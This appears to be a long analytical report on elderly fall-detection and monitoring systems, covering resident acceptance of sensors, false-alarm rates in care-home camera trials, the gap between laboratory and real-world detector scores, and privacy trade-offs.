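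Berridge proposed that designers and housing staff should give residents an "opportunity for boundary management". Users and former users had described the relationship between monitoring and privacy in five different ways, so no single privacy setting would suit all of them. Residents would need ways to decide how much information the system and the people behind it could get about them, and to change their minds later.

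QuietCare gave residents very few options. They could accept the whole system or have it removed, and anyone who wanted something in between had to work around it by hurrying or giving up the recliner. Boundary management would replace some of these workarounds with ordinary choices. A resident who likes long baths could ask for a longer time limit in the bathroom, and one who dreads waking her daughter could ask the centre to try a neighbour first at night. Staff would also have to tell residents why they had come to the door, because residents can't manage a boundary without knowing when someone has crossed it.

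Berridge did not test a version of QuietCare with such controls, so we cannot tell from the interviews whether more residents would have accepted it. Controls would have done nothing for those who wanted a human helper, and they might have been little use to residents with dementia. Later interviews with people who receive home-delivered meals offer some support for the idea. One client's son, aged 62, told Berridge that the more people feel that their privacy is under attack, "the more and more degraded some can feel." If that is right, a resident's sense of dignity depends partly on whether she can limit the intrusion.

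### Why uptake differed between groups of immigrants

More than 200 residents of the six buildings had been born in Russia, and none of them adopted QuietCare. Their social workers gave two main explanations. Most of these residents had Medicaid, which paid for a call alarm, and they saw too little benefit in adding a second system. They also believed that an older person who needs help should get it from another person. One social worker described their attitude as "Why should I depend on a piece of plastic for my life?" Another attributed it to "socialist thinking", since her clients had grown up in a country that provided services such as free education.

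Some Chinese and Korean residents accepted the system, mostly those who had no one to depend on or little contact with their families, but they did not expect it to do much for them. They then gave it up at a higher rate than any other group. At least four of the eight people who left during the year were Chinese or Korean American. Many were already unhappy that their children had asked them to live in senior housing. A false alarm that got those children out of bed added to this existing strain.

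Berridge and colleagues interpret the residents' reluctant acceptance through Confucian ethics, which is best known for children's duty to their parents but also includes a relationship of trust and loyalty between a benevolent authority and its subjects. The social workers controlled access to public services and treated residents with respect in a city where many had faced hostility. On this reading, accepting the sensors was a way to honour that relationship and give something back.

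A simpler explanation is that tenants, wherever they come from, find it hard to refuse a person who translates their letters and arranges their benefits. But this cannot be the full explanation, because the Russian-born residents also had social workers who spoke their language and with whom they felt at ease, and they all refused. Their Medicaid call alarms may explain the difference just as well as their upbringing does. Berridge and colleagues do not report how many of the Chinese and Korean residents had such alarms, so the two explanations cannot be separated.

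The company's conduct also played a part. The name QuietCare did not translate into Korean, so a social worker had to write it out and teach her clients to pronounce it. The company supplied no leaflets in other languages, and its brochures and website showed no older Asian people. The same social worker recalled that two company representatives who gave a presentation were "far from sensitive". The English-first phone calls were another obstacle. The company could have removed most of these obstacles, none of which was a cultural preference of the residents.

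Research on other devices also suggests that how a service is offered affects whether people want it. Berridge and colleagues cite an ethnographic comparison of call alarms in Sweden and the United States. Older Swedes received the alarm through their care workers as part of public home care and regarded it as a right. Older Americans saw it as something to buy, had more doubts and were less likely to use it. Several studies also found that older people of colour in the United States use mobility aids more than white people do, so minority groups there do not avoid assistive equipment in general.

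The findings about particular groups need caution because most of them come from social workers, who spoke of "Asian" and "Russian-speaking" residents as if each were one group. The numbers are also so small that the pattern of departures would look quite different if two Korean residents had kept the system for another year. Berridge and colleagues say they don't expect all Russian-speaking immigrants to reject monitoring. The refusal by more than 200 people is a more reliable result because it doesn't depend on a handful of cases, though the reasons for it are second-hand.

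### Whether it was irrational to refuse

A relative or a housing manager might still find the refusals irrational. These older people each had several illnesses, and for five dollars a month they could have had a system that might shorten the time they lay on the floor after a fall.

Some residents did base their decision on a mistake. They suspected that the sensors were cameras and did not believe the social workers who told them otherwise. The careful vocabulary probably added to their suspicion, since people who sense that someone is avoiding a word tend to suspect the worst. It is also doubtful that a call alarm is enough, since people in Cambridge seldom used theirs after a fall.

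Most of the reasons, however, do not come from misunderstanding the technology. The Russian-born residents wanted someone to come and help with daily life, and sensors at the bathroom door cannot help them wash or eat. They may also have worried that accepting a cheap substitute would weaken their claim to an aide, though the social workers did not report this.

Several Chinese and Korean residents questioned the assumption that they wanted to be rescued. "When the time comes, I am ready," they said. They did not want to prolong a life of severe disability. This is a considered position about death, and evidence that the sensors work does not refute it. But a person who falls may lie in pain for a day and survive, so being ready to die is not quite a reason to refuse help after a fall. A system that could promise comfort without the hospital might have appealed to some of them. QuietCare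 could not promise that, because its response ended with an ambulance.

The evidence of a benefit was also thin. Patel and Gunnarsson (2012), in *A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities*, reported fewer falls in a facility with QuietCare than in one without, but Patel worked for GE Healthcare, which sold the system. Residents of some other sensor homes were content with monitoring, so the refusals in these six buildings are evidence only of how people responded to this system, with its alert rules and call centre, and not of a general dislike of monitoring among older people.

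The residents who left are the hardest to dismiss as irrational because they had used the system, while those who accepted or refused it at the start were guessing. By the time one mother begged the social worker to let her leave, she knew how often the system called her children and how little it had done for her.

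## AI cameras in two South Australian care homes

In a care home, alerts go to paid staff in the building rather than to family, so a false alarm takes a carer away from another resident. From March 2021 to March 2022, the government of South Australia tested cameras and microphones with automatic detection in two care homes. The system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody could confirm as real.

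The government began the pilot because of abuse rather than falls. InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in 'botched' aged care CCTV trial* (2022) traces it to an Adelaide nursing home where a carer abused a resident in 2015 and the resident's daughter filmed the abuse with a hidden camera. Frank Pangallo, a member of the state parliament, lobbied for cameras in residents' bedrooms. COTA SA, an organisation of older people, was more cautious. It supported a pilot because some people wanted the government to install cameras everywhere without testing them first (Slater, *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care*, 2022).

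### How an alert reached the staff

The state health department, SA Health, ran both homes. Mount Pleasant was the aged care service of a district hospital, and Northgate House was a specialist residential mental health service. The department put cameras and sound recorders in common areas, outdoors and in bedrooms. Bedroom devices stayed off unless the resident or a guardian agreed. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that 41 of the 57 residents or their guardians agreed (72 percent). They could withdraw consent at any time, according to Australian Seniors News. In Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2021), the minister then in charge said some families were reluctant until the health team briefed them.

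The software looked for falls, calls for help, screams and a category called "assist". When it detected one, it texted an independent monitoring centre, and an operator there telephoned the home. Alalouff reports in *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms* that the operators did not view any footage. They could only pass alerts on, so a carer in the home had to go and look each time.

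The system saved video of each event, from 90 seconds before it to five minutes after, and the homes stored these clips for seven years. An authorised person could review them later, but the clips did not help carers decide whether to run when they picked up the phone.

### About 16 false alarms per home per day

SA Health hired the consulting firm PwC to evaluate the pilot. If the 12,000 alerts were split evenly between the two homes over a full year, each home had about 16 a day, or one every hour and a half. It is not certain that the split was even or that the system ran all year. The government later said in a written answer, also published as Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, that a four-month calibration phase had shortened the active trial. If all the alerts had come in the other eight months, each home would have had about 25 a day.

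The lower figure is probably closer, because PwC counted alerts over the whole 12 months and found that they had already overwhelmed staff in the first few months. It works out to about four false alarms per week for each of the 57 residents. Some of these alerts may have been real, since a resident could have got up after a fall before anyone arrived to check, but PwC called them false alerts.

SA Health and the two homes had expected up to 10 false alerts a day, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. The homes together had about 33 a day. One of the staff's complaints, according to InDaily, was that managers had described 10 a day as acceptable.

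The system also missed most of the events it was supposed to detect. Alalouff reports that it detected less than two percent of real events between July and December 2021, and 22 percent between January and March 2022. Calibration should have been finished by July, four months after the start, so the system was supposed to be ready even when it was detecting less than two percent of events.

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were real, must have been very low. If the system had detected one real event every day for a year, only about three percent of its alerts would have been real. That estimate is generous, because at a detection rate of two percent, one correct alert a day would require 50 real events a day among 57 people.

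### Kneeling carers, coats and garbage bags

Many of the false alarms came from staff looking after residents. Carers often drop to one knee to talk to someone in a chair or help them stand, and the software registered this as a fall. False alarms spiked in October 2021, when the project added a "sit fall" alert for crouching movements. These alerts made up a high percentage of the year's total although they existed for only the last six months, so staff may have had well over 16 false alarms a day then.

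The phone-based detector described earlier made the opposite error and missed real falls onto one knee. To catch those falls, a designer needs another way to distinguish them from a carer kneeling, such as taking account of who else is in the room. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, a feasibility study, describes a system that estimates from video how close the nearest nurse is before it decides whom to alert. In South Australia, a carer helping a resident could cause the software to call a second carer to check on that resident.

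Other triggers had nothing to do with care. The software mistook a coat draped over a chair for a person. A staff member told the minister that flicking open a garbage bag could set off the alarm. Background noise triggered the microphones, and residents who were active in their rooms or often called out loudly were more likely to cause alerts. Cluttered rooms produced more alerts than bare ones, and moving the furniture also increased alerts. A care home that wanted fewer alerts would therefore have had a reason to keep residents' belongings out of their bedrooms.

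The project tried to fix these problems one at a time. Technicians reduced the sensitivity of the microphones, added cameras to cover blind spots, and patched the software to distinguish people from objects. The supplier's staff came to the homes and acted out movements for the system to learn from. Some fixes had drawbacks. A less sensitive microphone picks up less dining room noise, but it is also less likely to pick up a weak voice calling for help.

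### How a real fall went unanswered

Staff received too many alerts from the beginning. During the trial, the project introduced a way to pause the system and its alerts. This gave staff some relief, but nobody would have received an alert about a real fall during a pause. In the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one that they missed was for a real fall.

Staff may have missed other falls, because an unanswered alert can be counted as a missed fall only if someone discovers that it was real, and a resident who got up alone might never have mentioned it. The published findings also do not establish whether the resident in the known case was harmed.

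PwC wrote that staff were no longer "able" to respond, which suggests that they missed the fall because they had run out of time. If each alert took five minutes, an illustrative figure, 12,000 alerts would take 1,000 hours. Chris Picton, the health minister when the evaluation came out, compared the system to the boy who cried wolf, which suggests that staff had stopped believing it. Both explanations are probably true. A carer who is giving out medication and knows that nearly every alert is false has a good reason to finish before going to look, but a resident who has really fallen would then be left waiting.

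By the final months the software was detecting about one real event in five, far more than before, but staff had already learned to expect nothing from it. Better software would not have restored their trust immediately, because they could not tell which alerts had improved.

### A botched trial of cameras that people accepted

Picton called the pilot "botched". It was a project of the previous government, led by a rival party, but Pangallo, who had campaigned for cameras, criticised it too, calling it an "unmitigated disaster". The opposition's spokesperson for ageing, Penny Pratt, replied that the system had only caused some residents to be "over attended to", and that this was better than doing nothing.

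Pratt had a point about the residents, because iTnews reports that most were unconcerned by the false alarms and that some found the extra attention comforting. Those residents resemble the QuietCare user who kept her flat hot because she liked the phone calls. But the carers had other people to look after, and staff said that responding to false alarms delayed care and medication.

The evaluation was also more favourable to cameras than Picton's verdict suggests. According to National Seniors Australia's *Aged care CCTV trial ‘failures’ reported*, it found that residents, families and staff broadly accepted them. People can accept a camera and still be fed up with the software that sends its alerts. By contrast, about 98 percent of residents in the American senior housing refused sensors that had no camera.

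The tenants in the American buildings decided for themselves, but in South Australia a guardian could decide for the resident, so the 72 percent partly reflects what guardians were willing to accept. Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) estimates that two-thirds of people in Australian care homes have moderate to severe cognitive impairment. It warns that a resident may forget agreeing, and that a form signed on admission may not reflect what the person wants later.

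PwC raised concerns about the privacy of residents whom staff washed or helped to use the toilet in their bedrooms. As residents become frailer, more of this care moves into the bedroom, so a camera that once recorded someone reading may later record them being undressed. Slater adds that a camera may discourage residents from having sex. According to *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial* (2022), a statement by the nurses' union ANMF (SA Branch), staff worried more about residents' dignity than about being monitored at work.

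The "Assist" alert was originally called "violence", and the project changed the label after carers who kept getting false alerts felt accused of abuse. A deeper problem was that these alerts went to the home's own staff. The nearest carer is the right person to call when a resident falls, but if a carer is hurting a resident, the alert should go to someone else. National Seniors Australia reports that the evaluation reached a similar conclusion, that monitoring for safety and monitoring for abuse need different systems.

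PwC found no evidence that the pilot had made care better or worse. Dementia Australia took the pilot as a sign that video surveillance may disrupt care, which fits what staff reported but goes further than PwC's finding. A benefit would have been hard to detect with 57 residents and software that missed most events. PwC also noted that it had not assessed the technology's capability, and that the project may have allowed too little time to adapt the technology to a care home. The pilot cost 839,564 Australian dollars, against a budget of 785,000. Afterwards the homes switched the equipment off but left it in place.

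### Camera lamps in English care homes

The South Australian software is now more than five years old, so its detection rates are weak evidence about current products. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, published by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues in April 2026, gives more recent results from a much larger deployment in north-west England. The local health service had paid for 800 ceiling lamps with built-in cameras, made by Nobi, and offered them to about 80 care homes with many falls. Each home put them in roughly a fifth of its bedrooms, for the residents most likely to fall.

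When a lamp detects a fall, it first asks the resident if they are okay, according to Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*. If the resident calls for help or does not answer, it sends staff a message. Residents can choose whether the message includes a full image, a stick figure or no image. This choice affects only what staff see, since the lamp monitors the room day and night regardless.

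Several features address problems that staff had in South Australia. Carers can look at the image before deciding how urgently to respond. THIIS's *NHS evaluation links AI enabled lighting with fewer falls related hospital admissions* reports that, in a Suffolk evaluation of the same lamps, images helped staff distinguish falls from controlled descents. After dealing with a fall, staff can turn off detection in that room for 15 minutes or longer while they continue to help the resident.

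The lamps also spent their first weeks in a learning mode, recording falls but sending no alerts. The project switched on alerts only after staff were trained and the lamps had a stable connection. In South Australia, staff had to answer alerts while the software was still learning.

Staff took an average of 11 minutes to reach a resident after a fall in the learning mode, without alerts, and three minutes with alerts. This is the most convincing result, because it is hard to see what else would have made staff arrive so much sooner. Falls decreased from 1.85 to 1.28 per resident per month, or by about 32 percent after statistical adjustment. Ambulance call-outs dropped by 23 percent compared with homes that had no lamps.

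The decrease in falls is more surprising, because Capstick and colleagues' review of earlier research found that most fall detectors had not reduced falls. But these lamps also light up when a resident gets out of bed and can alert staff when someone at high risk is sitting on the edge of the bed. Staff used the recordings to work out why a person had fallen, then moved furniture or asked a doctor to review medication.

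The effect may be smaller elsewhere. The supplier provided the data on falls, and some of the evaluation's authors ran the programme. The project chose homes with many ambulance calls, and managers chose the residents they thought most likely to fall. Unusually high numbers tend to come down on their own, and a comparison with homes that were not randomly assigned may not fully correct for this. In an earlier pilot with eight lamps in one home, falls dropped by 84 percent.

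The residents' own views are also less clear. The evaluation relied mainly on staff and managers to judge residents' quality of life, and 54 percent of managers believed that the lamps had improved residents' wellbeing. An alert when someone sits up in bed may prevent a fall, but it can also bring a carer to someone who only wanted to sit up. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a review of research in hospitals and care homes, lists reduced dignity, disturbed sleep and feelings of restriction among the known drawbacks of bed and chair alarms.

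Alert fatigue also occurred outside the South Australian pilot. In July 2023, the same English health service introduced cheap radar sensors, and homes reported false alarms and so much alert fatigue that the service looked for another product. *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System* found that healthcare staff cared less about the type of sensor than about whether it worked reliably without too many or too few alarms.

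Nobi's lamps may well do better, but none of the evaluation's seven key findings is a false alarm rate. The evaluation mentions reports of 100 percent accuracy and no missed falls at earlier pilot sites, but a lamp can catch every fall and still raise many false alarms. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* analyses 6,272 hours of depth-camera recordings, which are a better basis for a false alarm rate.

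## A depth camera that detects falls, and the arithmetic of false alarms

Between October 2022 and October 2023, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues monitored seven residents of a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. A fall-detecting camera on the ceiling recorded each resident around the clock for 22 to 63 days. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* was published in September 2026, so the results describe software from at least three years ago.

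All seven residents in the study had fallen at least once in the previous year, which let the researchers record 74 falls in only 267 days of monitoring. Four had Parkinson's disease and two had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rarer brain disease that also causes frequent falls. The seventh had a related disorder and did not fall during the study. The researchers excluded people with severe dementia.

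### From infrared light to an alert

The camera detected falls in five steps:

1. It sent out near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and captured the reflection. This produced a greyscale image and the distance to each surface, five times a second, whether the lights were on or off. A motor turned the camera to keep the resident in view.
2. Software inside the camera found the person in the image and marked 18 points on the body, such as the shoulders and knees.
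3. The software joined these points into a skeleton and added the distances, which gave it a moving stick figure in three dimensions.
4. It tracked how the figure moved and changed posture, for example from standing to lying.
5. If the movement met certain criteria for a fall, the camera raised an alert.

The company that supplied the technology keeps those criteria secret, so other researchers cannot check how the software distinguishes a fall from sitting down hard.

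An error in the second step carries through to every later step. While monitoring the first four residents, the researchers found that the software sometimes failed to find the person in the infrared image or misplaced the body points. An update mainly addressed these two problems. The researchers then tested the software without further changes on the other three residents, whose recordings had not been used in the update.

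Two researchers watched all the video to count the falls, without knowing what the camera or the staff had reported. One of them worked for the company that runs the facility. They found 75 falls and excluded one that happened outside the camera's view.

### More falls than the staff knew about

The staff recorded 21 of the 74 falls (28.4 percent). They learned of falls by seeing them, hearing a thud or being told, so a resident who got up quickly and said nothing could easily keep a fall private. The camera detected 39 falls (52.7 percent) and did better after the update.

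| | Before the update | After the update | Whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Days of monitoring | 122 | 145 | 267 |
| Falls on video | 40 | 34 | 74 |
| Detected by the camera | 16 (40%) | 23 (67.6%) | 39 (52.7%) |
| Recorded by staff | 11 (27.5%) | 10 (29.4%) | 21 (28.4%) |
| False alarms | 15 | 32 | 47 |
| Positive predictive value | 52% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

Kamo and colleagues do not give the number of false alarms, but their other figures imply it. After the update, 23 correct alerts made up 41.8 percent of the total, so 32 of the 55 alerts were false. The same calculation for the whole study gives 47 false alarms, which leaves 15 for the period before the update.

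After the update, sensitivity rose from 40 to 68 percent, but false alarms also rose, from 0.12 to 0.22 per resident per day. It is impossible to say how much of either change the software caused, because the residents were different people. The 67.6 percent sensitivity has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 83 percent, which is probably too narrow because three people had all 34 falls.

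The way these residents fell may explain some of the errors. Seventy-three percent of the falls were backward, and in 77 percent the resident landed on their buttocks. When the resident is reduced to a stick figure, such a fall can look much like dropping into a low chair.

A rate of 0.22 per day means one or two false alarms per resident per week, compared with about four in the South Australian homes. Even at the lower rate, staff in a home with 30 monitored residents would have to answer six or seven false alarms a day.

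### The same camera with someone who rarely falls

Positive predictive value depends on the resident as well as the camera. Suppose that a resident falls f times per day on average and the camera detects a share s of those falls. It then raises s·f correct alerts per day. If it also raises r false alarms per day, the share of alerts that are correct is:

PPV = s·f / (s·f + r)

After the update, there were 34 falls in 145 days, so f was 0.23. With s at 0.676, the camera raised about 0.16 correct alerts per day. It also raised 32 false alarms over the same period, so r was about 0.22. Dividing 0.16 by the sum of 0.16 and 0.22 gives 0.42, which matches the published figure.

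Suppose the same camera watches a woman who falls once a year. It would still raise 0.22 false alarms per day, or about 80 a year, but it would detect only 0.68 falls a year. Its positive predictive value would be 0.8 percent. Her daughter would get an alert every four or five days and would wait an average of a year and a half for a real one.

| How often the resident falls | False alarms per detected fall | Positive predictive value |
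|---|---|---|
| Every four days, as in the study | 1.4 | 42% |
| Once a week | 2.3 | 30% |
| Once a month | 10 | 9% |
| Once a year | about 120 | 0.8% |
| Once in three years | about 360 | 0.3% |

Detecting more falls would barely change this. If the camera caught every fall, the positive predictive value for the woman who falls once a year would rise from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. For half of her alerts to be real, the camera could raise only about two false alarms every three years, less than a hundredth of its current rate.

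The calculation assumes that r would be the same in a different home, which might be wrong. A steadier person probably makes fewer sudden movements that look like falls, and no carers come in to kneel beside her. But she may have a dog, or grandchildren who play on the floor, and her home has more space to monitor than one room of 13.5 square metres. The estimate of r is also based on three people. Even if r were ten times lower, she would get eight false alarms a year and about 92 percent of her alerts would still be false.

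### Why laboratory scores are so much higher

Recent reviews of fall detectors give a very different impression. *Fall Detection in Elderly People* (Gorce and Jacquier-Bret, 2025) combined the results of 80 studies and found average scores of around 90 percent. It lists 25 studies that reported a perfect score on at least one measure.

*The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes three wearable detectors with an accuracy of 95 to 100 percent. Nobody with dementia took part in any of the three tests. In one of them, seven healthy people in their twenties staged 35 falls and performed 70 other actions, such as sitting, lying down and jumping, and the device classified all 105 correctly. One of the few deployments in the review, a radar in a nursing home, detected the only fall that occurred among the 13 residents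 who had it.

Detectors that do well on staged falls tend to do much worse on real ones. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) trained six detection methods on the movements of volunteers who fell on purpose, then tested them on 150 real falls. They scored each method by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. Five methods scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on staged falls but only 0.37 to 0.62 on real ones, mostly because they missed falls. The sensitivity of one method dropped from 95 to 24 percent.

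The sixth method was less accurate on staged falls, but a person can read the patterns it learns, and these help explain the drop. After training on staged falls, all the patterns it most strongly associated with falling included a hard impact, above 2.5 g. After training on real falls, some of the strongest patterns included a medium impact instead, similar to climbing stairs. An older person who slides off the edge of a bed may not hit the floor hard, so software trained only on volunteers' staged falls may miss the fall.

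Video has the same problem. In *OmniFall* (2025), a model trained on one set of staged falls scored a perfect F1 on other videos from that set, but only 0.59 on footage from outside the laboratory.

Many developers also train and test their software on parts of the same dataset, as Gorce and Jacquier-Bret point out. The test data then come from the same sensor in the same place as the training data, and sometimes from the same people.

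Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, measured how much a new room affects fall detection. They work for Senecta, which is developing a home monitor. They built two conventional detectors using thermal video from a laboratory. In tests in the same laboratory, on people who were not in the original video, one detector caught 94 percent of the falls and the other caught all of them. Each misclassified 1.1 percent of the harmless clips as falls. In a lived-in bedroom with a desk, the same detectors raised 23.9 and 14.2 false alarms a day.

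A short scripted test can't predict such a rate. In *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection*, eight people performed 80 harmless movements, and the system raised two false alarms, both when someone lay down on the floor quickly and forcefully. The number of false alarms per week would depend on how often a resident does that at home, and the researchers rightly did not calculate it.

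Even a test on real falls can make a detector look better than it would be at home. On the real falls in Aderinola and colleagues' study, one method had a positive predictive value of 90 percent and a sensitivity of 48 percent. But each recording lasted 20 minutes and contained a fall, which amounts to 72 falls a day. Putting these numbers into the formula gives almost four false alarms a day. This estimate is rough, because people may move more than usual in the minutes around a fall and they sleep for part of the day. Even so, a detector could have a positive predictive value of 90 percent in a test, and nearly all of its alarms could still be false with an ordinary resident.

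### False alarm rates outside the laboratory

The most useful figures come from running a detector while people go about their normal lives. Few such figures exist, and most cover only a short time.

In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, nine residents of a long-term care facility wore sensors for 214 hours in total. The system detected the only fall and raised ten false alarms, about 1.1 per day. It raised none among five young adults, but they wore the sensors for only 29 hours. At the residents' rate, one would expect one or two false alarms in that time, so this is weak evidence that young people cause fewer.

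*Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* reports an average of 2.2 false alarms a day for three people who carried a phone in their pocket. The individual rates were 1.0, 1.1 and 4.6, so the average describes none of them well.

*Automated Detection of Real-World Falls* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wan and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.65 false alarms a day for a body-worn detector used by people with multiple sclerosis, or between four and five a week. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a review by Dini, Comi and Leocani (2025), gives the same daily rate but wrongly converts it to two or three a week.

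| System and setting | Monitoring | Falls detected | False alarms per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera in a Parkinson's facility, after the update | 3 people, 145 days in total | 23 of 34 | 0.22 |
| Body-worn detector, people with multiple sclerosis | 25 people, 8 weeks | 92% of 54 | 0.65 |
| Body-worn sensors in a care facility | 9 people, 214 hours in total | 1 of 1 | 1.1 |
| Phone, people with leg amputations | 3 people, 2 to 7 days each | No falls occurred | 2.2 |
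| Thermal camera with a trained detector | 1 room, 76 hours | 6 of 9 staged falls in view | 14.2 |
| Thermal camera with a language model | 1 room, 76 hours | 4 of 9 staged falls in view | 0 |

The rate for multiple sclerosis may be too low. Hildebrand, Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Fall Detection Methods in People with Multiple Sclerosis*, also followed 25 people for eight weeks and compared a body-worn detector with paper calendars and falls the wearers reported themselves. The detector had the same sensitivity, 92 percent, but only eight percent of its alerts were real falls. That works out to about 0.9 false alarms a day.

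Hildebrand and colleagues counted a fall as real only if at least two of the three methods had recorded it. If someone fell and only the detector recorded it, they counted its alert as false. The true rate may therefore be below 0.9. Kamo and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every alert against video.

These results also show that positive predictive values are hard to compare across studies, because they depend on how often the participants fall. The detector in Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues' study caught a larger share of falls than the depth camera did and raised about three times as many false alarms. Its positive predictive value was only about five percent, compared with 42 percent for the camera. Much of that difference arises because the participants with multiple sclerosis fell about once every 26 days, while the residents in Japan fell about once every four. If the residents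 had also fallen once every 26 days, the camera's positive predictive value would have been about 11 percent.

Even 26 days is a short interval, since the participants had joined a trial of a programme to prevent falls. *Movement Intensity in the Minutes Before a Fall*, a later analysis of the same recordings, notes that some of them may have been receiving the programme while they wore the detector. If the programme worked, it would have lowered the detector's positive predictive value by reducing the number of falls to detect.

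The language model in the last row of the table is Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that can also process video and sound. When sound and movement suggested that something had happened, Junca and Junca's system sent the model a short thermal clip and asked whether someone had fallen. It reported no falls in the 395 clips from ordinary life. That is far better than the trained detectors, but 76 hours is too short to show that it beats the depth camera. At the depth camera's rate of 0.22 false alarms a day, we would expect fewer than one in that time, so the model's zero could easily be luck.

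The model also missed five of the nine staged falls that the camera could see, mainly because one sentence in its instructions told it not to count a person who goes out of view as having fallen. Without that sentence, it detected all nine and raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 clips, though it mistook people who lay down on purpose for people who had fallen. The result is promising for AI caretakers, but it comes from a single room and from falls staged by people testing the system.

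### What processing inside the camera protects

Kamo and colleagues call their system privacy-preserving because the camera analyses the images itself. In ordinary use, it would need to send out only an alert. The images would stay on the device, so nobody could intercept them on the way to a server and no employee could browse old footage.

During the study, however, the researchers also recorded the video, and two of them watched all of it. The footage included residents getting dressed in their own rooms, which is when four of the 74 falls happened. The residents had given written consent, and the researchers needed the video to learn that the camera had missed 35 falls.

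But the recordings also show that even if a device processes images internally, people may still see them, because someone can decide to record them. A resident looking up at the camera could not tell whether it was saving or discarding the images, and she would see it turn to follow her either way.

Processing images inside the camera does not reduce false alarms either. After each one, somebody has to check on the resident, by phone or in person. A woman may accept the camera because nobody will watch her dressing, but if the software mistakes a movement for a fall while she is dressing, a carer may come to her door.

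Deleting the images also makes it harder to know how well the camera works. A care home that keeps no video can still count false alarms, because staff go to the room and find nothing wrong. It has no similar way to count missed falls, and in this facility the staff knew of fewer than three in ten. A home could record for a few weeks, with the residents' consent, to measure the camera's sensitivity, but during those weeks the residents would have much less privacy than the camera normally allows.

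By contrast, Junca and Junca's prototype sends all its thermal images and sound to a server, which archives them minute by minute. It also passes selected clips to Google's model. The thermal images do not show faces, but the microphone picks up whatever people say in the room.

Junca and Junca also found in the archive an afternoon of staged falls that was missing from the project's records. They noticed it because the model had flagged four of the falls, and they corrected their data accordingly. A son with access to a similar archive could learn of a fall that his mother had decided not to mention.

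## Sensor homes where most residents accepted monitoring

About 98 percent of the tenants offered QuietCare refused it, but some people in similar circumstances have agreed to sensors and kept them. *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-cost system installed in the homes of 49 people living in poverty in the north-western United States. Forty-six kept the sensors for the full six months, one took part for five months, one took part for four, and one withdrew after installation.

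The participants had at least two chronic conditions and an income at or below the federal poverty level, which was $14,580 a year for someone living alone. Of the 48 whose data the researchers analysed, 44 lived alone. Sixteen spoke Cantonese, Mandarin, Korean or Vietnamese, and one spoke Russian. The youngest was 54, because local organisations had advised the researchers that chronic illness often starts earlier in minority communities. The study excluded people with dementia or severe mental illness, and anyone whose pets might set off the sensors.

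### A system that kept office hours

Tenants, housing managers, nurses, engineers and community health workers from several ethnic groups designed the system together. Each home got six small units that recorded movement, temperature, humidity and light. The system used no cameras, and its hardware cost less than $400 per home.

The software compared each resident's recent behaviour with their own routine and looked for six kinds of change. It sent a "Homebody" alert if the resident had not used the door for 48 hours. The other alerts concerned eating, bathing, daytime rest, restless nights and changes in sleeping hours. The designers worded the alerts so that they would not sound like a reproach or frighten anyone.

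The system sent each alert first to the resident, by email and then, if they had not replied within an hour, by text message. If they still didn't reply, it contacted a relative or friend they had chosen. If that person didn't reply either, a community health worker telephoned the resident and involved a nurse if necessary. The system sent alerts only from nine to six on weekdays, so it didn't report a problem on Friday night until Monday morning.

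This schedule made the system useless for responding to a fall, and the researchers told people before they signed up that it was not for emergencies. But it also meant that no alert could wake a daughter at night or bring an ambulance to the door, as QuietCare's had.

### Four alerts a week and few replies

The system sent 4,719 alerts, or about four per home per week. It sent each type of alert to a home at most once a week, so a home could get only about six a week. The average home got nearly two-thirds of the possible alerts, which suggests that the rules flagged a lot of ordinary behavior as a change in routine. One participant said, "my pattern is different from others, and the system was not getting it".

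About the same number of alerts per resident overwhelmed the staff in the South Australian care homes. In the sensor homes, nobody had to run to a bedroom, and most people ignored the messages. Residents answered nine percent of the alerts, mostly by text, and their relatives and friends answered another eight percent. Health workers and nurses dealt with 78 percent, usually more than five hours later.

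They contacted residents 1,060 times in response to alerts and intervened 72 times, or about once per 15 contacts. Most interventions were modest, such as listening to someone's worries or advising them to drink more fluids, rest, or take their medication as prescribed. Six times the nurse suggested calling a doctor or other provider that day, and four or five times she recommended urgent care. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether any of this kept people healthier.

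The system could also give false reassurance. One participant had symptoms but took the lack of an alert as a sign that she was well, although the researchers had warned everyone against this. A resident who trusts the sensors over her own symptoms may delay calling a doctor.

Residents much preferred a phone call to a message, especially when the call was in their own language. Many asked for the nurse's number. Residents worried about scams and often answered only numbers they recognised, so several saved the research team's number. One participant valued having "a nurse more available than to wait on the line for a nurse".

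Participants were therefore judging the sensors and the nurse together. Of the 48 participants, 33 rated how likely they were to recommend the system, giving an average of 8.7 out of 10. Twenty-two gave it a nine or ten, which is two-thirds of those who answered but slightly less than half of all participants. A company that sold the same sensors without the nurse could not expect the same ratings.

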